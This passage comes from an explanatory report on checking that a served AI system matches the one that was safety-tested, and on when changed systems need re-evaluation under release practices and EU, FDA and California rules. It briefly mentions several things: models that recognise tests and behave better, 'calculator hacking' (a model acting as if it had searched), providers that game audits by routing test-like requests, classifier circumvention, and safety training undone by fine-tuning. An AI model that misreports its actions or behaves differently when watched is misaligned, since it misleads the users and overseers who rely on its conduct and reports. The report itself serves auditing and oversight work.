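The retest also didn't cover some effects of the change. IIHS checked whether cars brake for obstacles, but drivers began complaining that cars using cruise control slowed suddenly with nothing ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints when the agency opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, reported that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the move from radar to cameras. The agency found no crashes, and reports fell to 19 in 2025. It took no action but didn't rule out a defect. An AI team could make a similar mistake by retesting only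 whether a changed model refuses dangerous requests, not whether it still answers harmless ones.

### Release practices

Software teams use several practices to prevent or limit such failures. One is to package the program once, test that package, and install the same package everywhere instead of rebuilding it for each stage. If Juniper's team had done this, the testers would have examined the four-bit model with the chat template that customers would get.

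Versioned configuration applies the same discipline to everything around the program. The team records the settings, prompts, flags and safeguards under a single version number, and changing any of them creates a new version. With such a record, Knight's engineers could have seen that the eighth server was on a different version, and they would have known that undoing the update meant changing both the code and the flag.

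In a staged rollout, the new version first serves a small share of users, and the team compares its results with the old version's before expanding. Anthropic promised a form of this for Claude Code after the product had problems in spring 2026. A staged rollout works only if the early stage includes real use of whatever changed and someone looks at the results.

If a release goes wrong, teams can roll the system back to an earlier version. They can rehearse the rollback before the release to find out whether the old version still works with everything around it. They can also set limits that stop the system automatically, before anyone has diagnosed the problem. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

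### How well these practices suit language models

Conventional software usually has a specification, which lets engineers say exactly when it has failed. Knight's router, for example, was supposed to stop once an order was filled. Nobody can write an equally precise rule for every answer about medicines. This advantage of conventional software is limited, though, because a specification can itself be wrong. Ariane's units shut down exactly as theirs required, and Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements rather than the code. Parts of an AI system can also have exact rules. Juniper's developers can make its tools block access to another customer's orders, whatever the model outputs.

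Changes also tend to have wider effects in a language model than in conventional software. Engineers can often show that a change to one part of a conventional program does not affect the others, although Power Peg broke because someone moved its counter for use elsewhere. A language model's behaviours are not separated in this way, so a limit on answer length can affect programming, and rounding the weights can affect refusals. A team therefore needs to run a broad set of tests after even a small edit.

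Many software teams check a release by comparing its output with the old version's, character by character. A language model's text can vary even at fixed settings, so this check would cause constant false alarms, and teams usually have to compare how often each version shows a given behaviour instead. Older software isn't always repeatable either. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the Tyler fault until the hospital's physicist explained how fast they had to type.

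Despite these differences, building each release once and versioning its configuration take little effort and work almost as well for language models as for other software. Weights, prompts, templates and settings are files, so engineers can check that two copies are identical even if the model's answers vary. But an operator that rents a model from another company can apply these practices only to its own prompts, tools and settings.

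A staged rollout is less powerful, because dangerous answers are rare and users may not recognise them. Suppose the new Juniper has 10,000 conversations a day in its first stage, and the old version gave a dangerous answer in one conversation per 1,000. The team would expect about 10 a day and could set an alarm at 16, which chance alone would trigger on about 5% of days. If the new version doubled the rate, the alarm would go off on about 84% of days. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, the team would need 100 days to collect as much evidence. It would also have to find the dangerous answers, perhaps by having another model read every conversation. A staged rollout therefore catches common, visible faults well, but rare ones require targeted tests before release.

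Rollback works well for a service that the developer runs, provided the developer restores the earlier prompts, filters and tools along with the weights. The earlier test results then apply again. But rollback doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done. For example, if that version saved a wrong drug dose in an assistant's memory, the restored version may read it. And a developer who has published a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

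## How can anyone check that the served system is the one that was evaluated?

A developer that keeps its configuration under version control can know exactly what it serves, but customers, regulators and outside researchers usually can't. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited the public documents of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 met the audit's full criterion for a "chain of custody". The term comes from criminal evidence, and here it means an unbroken record from a published safety result to the system that answers customers.

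### Three missing links

The audit looked for three things that providers don't consistently publish:

- a versioned evaluated artifact, meaning that the safety report names one exact version and not just a product such as "GPT-5"
- a served-version identifier, which tells customers which version produced their answer
- a rule for re-testing, which explains what changes lead to new tests or limit the earlier safety claims

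The rule matters even if the identifiers are perfect, because every update creates a version that the old report doesn't cover. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's answers alone can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update.

The auditors also sent test requests to live services. Behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated queries. Because no public information linked the services to a tested version, the auditors couldn't tell whether the model, a filter or something else caused the variation.

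Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine developers on similar questions in August 2026.

| Publicly available | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names in the API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documented names that customers can pin to one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that general model names currently point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
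| A way for outsiders to confirm that the API serves the tested system | 0 |

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The pattern suggests that developers test their models but don't connect the results to what they serve. General model names are a particular problem because they can stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, pointed to a succession of models over nineteen months. Chatbots are harder to trace than APIs. None of the seven developers that offer both publishes which snapshot its chatbot uses.

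### What system cards disclose about the tested version

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". According to Abraham and Bucknall, the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic came closest to linking its evaluations to the system it serves. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they don't describe the system customers use.

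A developer can also disclose in a card that it changed the system in response to the tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after resistance to jailbreaks got worse. To interpret such a model's jailbreak score, a reader needs to know whether testers measured it before or after the adjustment.

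Even a fixed snapshot name usually identifies only the model, not the filters or system prompt around it.

### Signed records and hashes

Inside the company, the simplest check starts with a record of the configuration, made when the test runs. This record, called a manifest, lists the weights, adapters, chat template, system prompt, decoding settings, filters, tools and software versions. For each file, it includes a hash, which is a number computed from the file's contents. The common method SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An engineer signs the manifest with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect later edits.

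Before release, a program can recompute the hashes on the production servers and compare them with the record. For Juniper, this would have revealed all six changes made after the test.

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that the server uses the file or that the file is safe. A different hash doesn't show whether the difference matters. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) points out that hashes fail to match after legitimate changes such as quantization or file format conversion.

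Messenger's alternative measures how clearly a model's internal signals separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Removing a model's safety training often weakens this separation. In cross-validation, the method classified 10 of 14 models correctly. One of its misses was an "uncensored" model that kept the normal internal pattern but complied with 97% of harmful requests. This kind of check can flag some tampered models, but it can't replace testing the model's behavior.

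Some parts of a configuration aren't fixed files. A router may keep learning, and web search returns new results every day. The record can include the router's version and the name of the search tool, but this doesn't guarantee that they will behave as they did in the test.

Outsiders can use a signature to check who made a record, but not whether the record is true. One possible solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software it has loaded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising way to prove which model is running, but the method requires special hardware and the provider's cooperation.

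Public hashes are already practical for some services. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash and later confirm that the same version is still in use, provided Replicate's servers run the version the hash identifies.

### Testing through the production path

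Even when every file matches, the parts may not work together as they did in the test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce the tool use of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving models. It recommends copies of the model with an updated chat template, so the weights alone were not enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

Testers can catch differences between the served and evaluated systems by sending at least some of their prompts through the same app or API that customers use. They also need to record the configuration version behind each answer, since one address can serve two versions during a staged rollout. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system that makes this easier for filters. Engineers never alter a released filter. They add a new version beside it, and a central program decides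 which version handles each customer's requests. Test results for an old version therefore remain valid for customers who still use it.

A new test account on the production system has none of a customer's saved memories or files, and the service may restrict it if it sends many harmful requests. Production tools can also cause real damage during a test, so testers need a copy of the production system with realistic but isolated tools for the most dangerous tasks.

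### Paired tests and how many prompts they need

If the records differ, or if some parts can't be compared, a paired test can measure whether behaviour has changed:

1. Choose the behaviours to check, such as dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals, and a fixed set of prompts.
2. Run the evaluated configuration twice to measure how often labels change through noise alone.
3. Decide on the smallest shift that would matter, and calculate the number of prompts needed.
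4. Send every prompt to both configurations during the same period.
5. Have a judge label the answers without knowing which configuration produced them.
6. Compare the label changes in each direction with McNemar's test, and read a sample of both.

The number of prompts depends on the shift d and the churn c (the share of labels that differ). For a test at 5% significance with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d), it is roughly

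n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

To detect a shift of 2 percentage points when 10% of labels change, the team needs about 1,950 prompts. About 195 labels would then differ, with an expected 117 changing in one direction and 78 in the other. An unpaired test, with different prompts for each configuration, would need about 6,500 prompts per configuration to detect a rise from 20% to 22%. Pairing helps because prompts that get the same label from both configurations add no noise to the comparison.

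| Shift to detect | Churn | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | about 310 |
| 2 points | 5% | about 970 |
| 2 points | 10% | about 1,950 |
| 2 points | 20% | about 3,900 |
| 1 point | 10% | about 7,800 |
| 0.1 points, from 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.3% | about 23,500 |

The last row assumes that the two configurations fail on different prompts. Under the same assumption, detecting a rise in Juniper's rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 2% would take about 2,350 questions, slightly more than the chain's testers used. Detecting a rise in a failure rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 would take about 235,000.

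A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. Even if the observed shift is zero, 1,950 prompts with 10% churn give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.4 to +1.4 points. The team can rule out larger shifts, but only for the behaviours and kinds of prompt it tested. Kaya's experiments with compressed models showed that a shift in one behaviour doesn't predict a shift in another.

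*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. The fixed set lets testers compare versions, and the fresh set can reveal problems that the fixed set misses. *RADE* also uses churn to find requests that someone should inspect, such as a question the system now answers but used to pass to a human. Churn records no change if both versions answer and only the new answer is wrong, so testers also have to judge the content of the answers.

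### Comparing a service's text with a trusted copy

An outsider usually can't run the evaluated configuration, but if the weights are public, they can run a trusted copy and compare its text with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. They sample several answers to the same prompts from the service and the copy, then count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the service runs the same model, an answer from the service and one from the copy should match about as often as two answers from the same source. The software can estimate how large a difference chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and redoing the calculation.

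In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were quantization and watermarking (changing word choices to leave a hidden signature). The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no audited company saw the results before publication.

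The equality test did worse in later experiments by Cai and colleagues, detecting quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also trained programs to recognise a model by its style, but these did no better than guessing at telling a model from its 8-bit copy. Asking the model was also unreliable, because fewer than 5% of answers about its size or quantization were correct, and a system prompt could make one company's model claim to be another's.

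A dishonest provider can make detection even harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests, or by sending requests that look like tests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists robustness to these tactics as a criterion for a good audit, along with accuracy and a small number of queries.

Larger substitutions are easier to find. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services by fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and 11 (45.83%) failed.

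The difference was large enough to affect research. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a substitution but not proof, and that it doesn't show the operator's intent. The three services aren't a random sample, so the failure rate may not apply to other resellers.

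### Cheap alarms for silent changes

A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy of it, but can compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These values vary slightly from request to request, so the method compares averages over many requests. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

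Chauvin and colleagues tested methods for detecting small changes to open models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing scored 0.670 and would cost $146. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed or explained a particular one. Log-probability tracking works only on services that reveal log probabilities, about 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter.

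*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts where the model's top two tokens are almost tied at temperature 0, so that repeated requests give different first words. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which only one of the words appears. The same near-ties make greedy decoding unreliable. The method scored 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while a version of equality testing adapted to temperature 0 scored 0.88 for $67 a year.

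In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. The hosting company's public log directly confirmed one, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights went to a different model with 14 billion. Nobody has confirmed the others, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

These alarms mainly help a customer decide when to repeat a more expensive safety test. They don't identify what triggered them or measure whether the system has become less safe. New hardware may trigger them as readily as a new model. They can also miss changes that affect only certain requests, such as a filter for biology questions.

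### What a host may legitimately change

Anyone running an equality test has to decide which differences are acceptable. Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so their audit flagged a service only if it differed from both. Under this rule, an 8-bit copy would count as a different model even if it refused the same requests. Whether that is unfair to the host depends on what the host promised its customers.

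Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting companies, Together AI, disclosed the number format it used for each model. Hosts may also add safeguards, as Microsoft's Azure does by default for OpenAI's models. Such changes are legitimate if customers know about them, but the developer's safety results may not apply to the altered service.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by telling hosts how to run its model and giving them tests. After users reported unexpectedly low scores for its K2 Thinking model, Moonshot AI found that wrong decoding settings had caused many of them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says Moonshot made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its API and other companies' services.

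Moonshot responded with a set of six checks. One verifies that a host enforces the required settings, which means rejecting requests with other values, according to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*. Others cover image input, long mathematical answers, tool use and programming. For tool use, EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a program that sends official prompts to the host and automatically compares the model's tool calls (when it makes them and how) with those from Moonshot's API. Running the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each.

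These checks are good at finding faulty installations, and the long answers can expose quantization errors that short tests miss. But none of the six checks measures refusals or other safety behaviour, and Kadadekar's compression experiments suggest that a host could pass them while serving a less safe copy of the model.

Outside testers may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers, six of which had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, for instance by forbidding use of the service to develop competing products.

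### Replaying past conversations

Most of these methods use prompts that testers chose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which instead uses a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. The software removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after a user message, and the candidate model writes the next reply. Another model labels the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, OpenAI measures the same behaviours in real use to check the simulation's predictions.

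The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results, though they had updated the method after the model's release. The studies of the earlier models were retrospective.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the gap is large, and it makes sense that ordinary conversations predict ordinary use better than prompts selected for difficulty.

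Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

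To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large difference from the rates in real use had to come from the test environment. The test environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the test replies and the software used in production, and they have since fixed that mismatch. Any developer with production data can use the same kind of replay to check how well its test setup reproduces the deployed configuration.

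Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. A coding agent may read and change hundreds of files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. It gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access. In a test on internal programming sessions, a judge model had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

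The simulation tests realistic inputs well, but it doesn't cover the full deployed configuration. The main study included only the "Thinking" models in ChatGPT and left out API customers, business accounts and conversations with attached files. It also generated only one new reply per conversation, so it couldn't show how users would respond to the new model or how errors might build up. A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

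The realism of the simulated conversations also gives a model less opportunity to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

Outsiders can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data.

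### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can detect | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signed records | Any change in a recorded file or setting | The served files, or a host that publishes hashes | Minutes of computing |
| Paired test | A shift in a chosen behaviour | Both configurations | About 1,950 prompts for a 2-point shift at 10% churn |
| Model equality test | A difference from a trusted copy or from earlier answers | Ordinary API access and reference answers | Under $1 per audit in 2024 |
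| Log-probability tracking | Small changes over time | An API that reveals log probabilities | About $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Near-tied prompts | Small changes over time | An API with temperature near 0 | About $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Moonshot's vendor checks | Wrong settings and lost abilities | The host's API and official results | About 15 hours on two servers |
| Deployment simulation | Changes in how often ordinary users meet a misbehaviour | Past conversations and the new model | Often 100,000 or more replies, plus grading |

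Only the paired test and the simulation measure safety directly. A developer can use hashes to check that nothing changed by accident, then run a paired test through the production system for the changes it made on purpose. For a customer who rents a closed model, the practical option is to save a few thousand answers from the day the product passed its own safety test, run a cheap alarm every hour, and resend the same prompts when the alarm goes off. The old version may no longer be available by then, so the customer also has to send the prompts twice on the first day to measure how much the answers normally change between runs.

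## When must a changed system be evaluated again?

A paired test can show whether a change has affected an AI system's behaviour, but someone first has to decide which changes need testing. Laws and regulators' guidance set the threshold for some systems. They mostly use words such as "substantial" and "material", so companies still have to judge whether a new prompt or a compressed copy of the model counts.

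### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement or as safety components in products. Before deployment, the provider (the company responsible for the system) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. *Article 43* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using the system.

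CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the Act's definition of a substantial change. A change qualifies if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

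This definition is hard to apply to a language model, because a team often can't tell whether a change affects accuracy or robustness until it has tested the changed system. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, instead refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. These changes affect who gets interviews but leave the code and training data the same.

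CERRE suggests that official guidelines should list the kinds of change that can affect compliance. Its own list includes fine-tuning, distillation, new tools, system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and reconfigured filters. It doesn't mention quantization or decoding settings, but its general criterion, a significant effect on the system's behaviour, could cover both.

When a changed product is assessed again, the EU's general guide to product rules lets the manufacturer skip tests of aspects that the change didn't affect. CERRE expects this guide to inform the AI Act's approach. For a language model, the manufacturer would need evidence of which aspects were unaffected, since even a limit on answer length can affect the code the model writes.

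The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and they were still in preparation in June 2026. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies preparing for the Act complains that the Act's definition of the term is vague and creates uncertainty.

The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) amended the Act in July 2026, giving companies more time to prepare. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and on August 2, 2028 for safety components in products. Systems already in service by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Operators therefore don't have to reassess every old system at once, but they also have a reason to put off improvements that would bring an old system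 under the rules.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes. The guidelines behind this rule aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

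The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Zhou and colleagues undid much of a Llama model's safety training with only 1,000 harmful examples.

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the model's original developer. When the original developer trains its model further, the result still counts as the same model (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). That doesn't exempt the developer from assessing the update. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

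Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid. The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing time per answer, new uses of the model and serious incidents.

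If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing it, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when their capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models rather than complete products, but under it developers should also consider the software likely to surround a model and monitor the model within their own products. They must include the system prompt in the report and describe how safeguards differ between released versions. The examples of grounds for an update don't include temperature changes, quantization or weaker filters, but any of these would require an update if it materially weakened the case that the risks are acceptable.

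### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI plan for changes in advance. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance also explains which changes still need an application.

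The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. If the provider specified a change in the original assessment and documentation, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification.

A plan of this kind for Juniper might allow the pharmacy chain to set the word limit between 60 and 150 words. Before each change, the team would send the same 1,950 questions to the old and new versions and count the answers that omit an important warning. The plan could allow release only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a rise of more than 2 percentage points. If the versions differed on whether they omitted a warning for 10% of the questions, the interval would extend about 1.4 points in each direction, so the measured rise could be at most about 0.6 points. Replacing the model would be outside the plan and need a broader evaluation.

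A planned change that improves one system can cause problems in another. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate a patient's risk before surgery and another to warn of deterioration afterwards. If the first system rates a patient low-risk, the second waits for larger changes in vital signs before raising an alarm. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer patient data, as its plan allows, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. But the warning system's maker validated it with the old risk scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A plan for changing an AI model or its filter should likewise include a test of both together.

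### California's law and company policies

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates the most powerful AI models. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can cross the threshold through updates. But the total doesn't help determine whether a change that takes little compute, such as a new prompt or a looser filter, makes a version "substantially modified".

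Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reports that the framework must include criteria for when to update it. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a brief justification, within 30 days. These deadlines apply to the framework, so they don't require a new test whenever the product changes.

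*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found that AI companies' public documents don't consistently explain which changes lead to new tests. Anthropic's promise to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt is clearer because it covers even a single added sentence, but it applies to only one product.

### Three changes under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to three changes made after the original evaluation. The FDA row is for a system that is part of a medical device.

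| Rule | Developer removes an adapter | Third party makes a 4-bit copy | Operator writes a new system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Same test, and the third party may become the provider | Same test, but a new purpose can also trigger an assessment |
| EU one-third rule | Doesn't apply to the original developer | Not triggered, because rounding needs little or no training | Not triggered, because a prompt needs no training |
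| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment before release if the change materially weakens the safety case | No clear duty for the third party | No clear duty for an outside operator |
| FDA change plan | No new application if the plan covers it | Covers only changes by the device's maker | No new application if the maker writes the prompt and the plan covers it |
| California's SB 53 | New report if the version is "substantially modified" | Probably no duty for a company that only compresses the model | Probably no duty for an outside operator |

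The GRAFT experiments showed that removing an adapter after the evaluation can change behaviour a great deal. A large change in a dangerous behaviour would be hard to call immaterial, even if it is an improvement, because the published result would no longer describe the product.

The rules are weakest for the 4-bit copy. Kadadekar found that compression can greatly reduce refusals, yet a person who compresses a model and posts the copy online may have no duty to test it. The EU's high-risk rules would apply only if someone used the copy in a high-risk system. Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and wants evaluations to state that version's numerical precision. Ferrara also wants compressed copies tested again with open-ended questions in several languages. Stating the precision would take almost no effort and would at least let users see that a result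 came from a different version.

A new system prompt can bring a general-purpose assistant under the high-risk rules without any change to its weights. In another of CERRE's examples, a company writes a prompt that makes a general-purpose chat system rank job applicants by their CVs. The company has given the system a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider and needs a conformity assessment. It is less clear whether the same applies when personnel staff use the assistant to summarise CVs but rank the applicants themselves. If a prompt leaves the purpose unchanged, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the prompt affects compliance, which an operator may only find out by testing.

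### How much testing is enough?

Companies have good reasons to resist a full evaluation after every change. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours searching for ways around Fable 5's classifiers, and nobody could repeat that search for each edit to a prompt. Delays can also be harmful. When old instructions made Grok praise Hitler, a strict rule against untested prompt changes would have forced xAI to keep the bot offline until it had tested the corrected prompt. Strict rules could also lead companies to combine changes into a few large releases, which would make it harder to find the cause of a problem.

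But the cost of a full evaluation is a weak reason to skip a small one. If Juniper's team made 30 changes a month and ran a paired test of 1,950 questions for each, it would collect 117,000 replies a month. A judge model could label them, and people could check a sample.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose each of five changes raises the share of Juniper's answers that omit important warnings by 1 percentage point. If the team compares each version only with the one before it, using 1,950 questions with 10% churn, it has only about a 29% chance of detecting each rise. There is about an 18% chance that it misses all five, a total rise of 5 percentage points. The same test would almost certainly detect the total rise if the team compared the fifth version with the one it originally evaluated. Teams therefore need to keep the original configuration available and regularly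 compare new versions with it.

The current rules mix three ways of deciding when to test. One is a fixed trigger, such as a computing threshold or a six-month deadline, which is easy for outsiders to check. NHTSA used a simple trigger when it removed its marks from Teslas without radar until it could test them. But computing thresholds don't account for prompts and filters, and a deadline can come too late. Claude Code's three problems lasted between 4 and 34 days, so all of them could have started and ended between two six-monthly reports.

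Limits agreed in advance suit changes that a company expects to make often. The company can release a routine update quickly, but it commits to a test and a pass mark before it knows the result. It must also do more work at the start. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A very broad plan could allow almost any change, so regulators need to check the proposed tests as carefully as the list of changes.

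Continuous testing can detect unplanned changes and gradual drift, but only in the behaviours it measures. The Code calls for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points developers can define by time, training, user access or new tools. Testing on live users also raises a legal question in Europe. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and CERRE says it is unclear how this applies when a company sends some users' requests to an unreleased version. High-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests, but general-purpose models seem to have no equivalent.

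For a product like Juniper, the chain could combine these methods. It could run a short paired test before every deliberate change, including changes to temperature and word limits. Each month, it could also compare the current system with the one originally evaluated. A new model, a new tool, a weaker safeguard or a new purpose would require a full evaluation.
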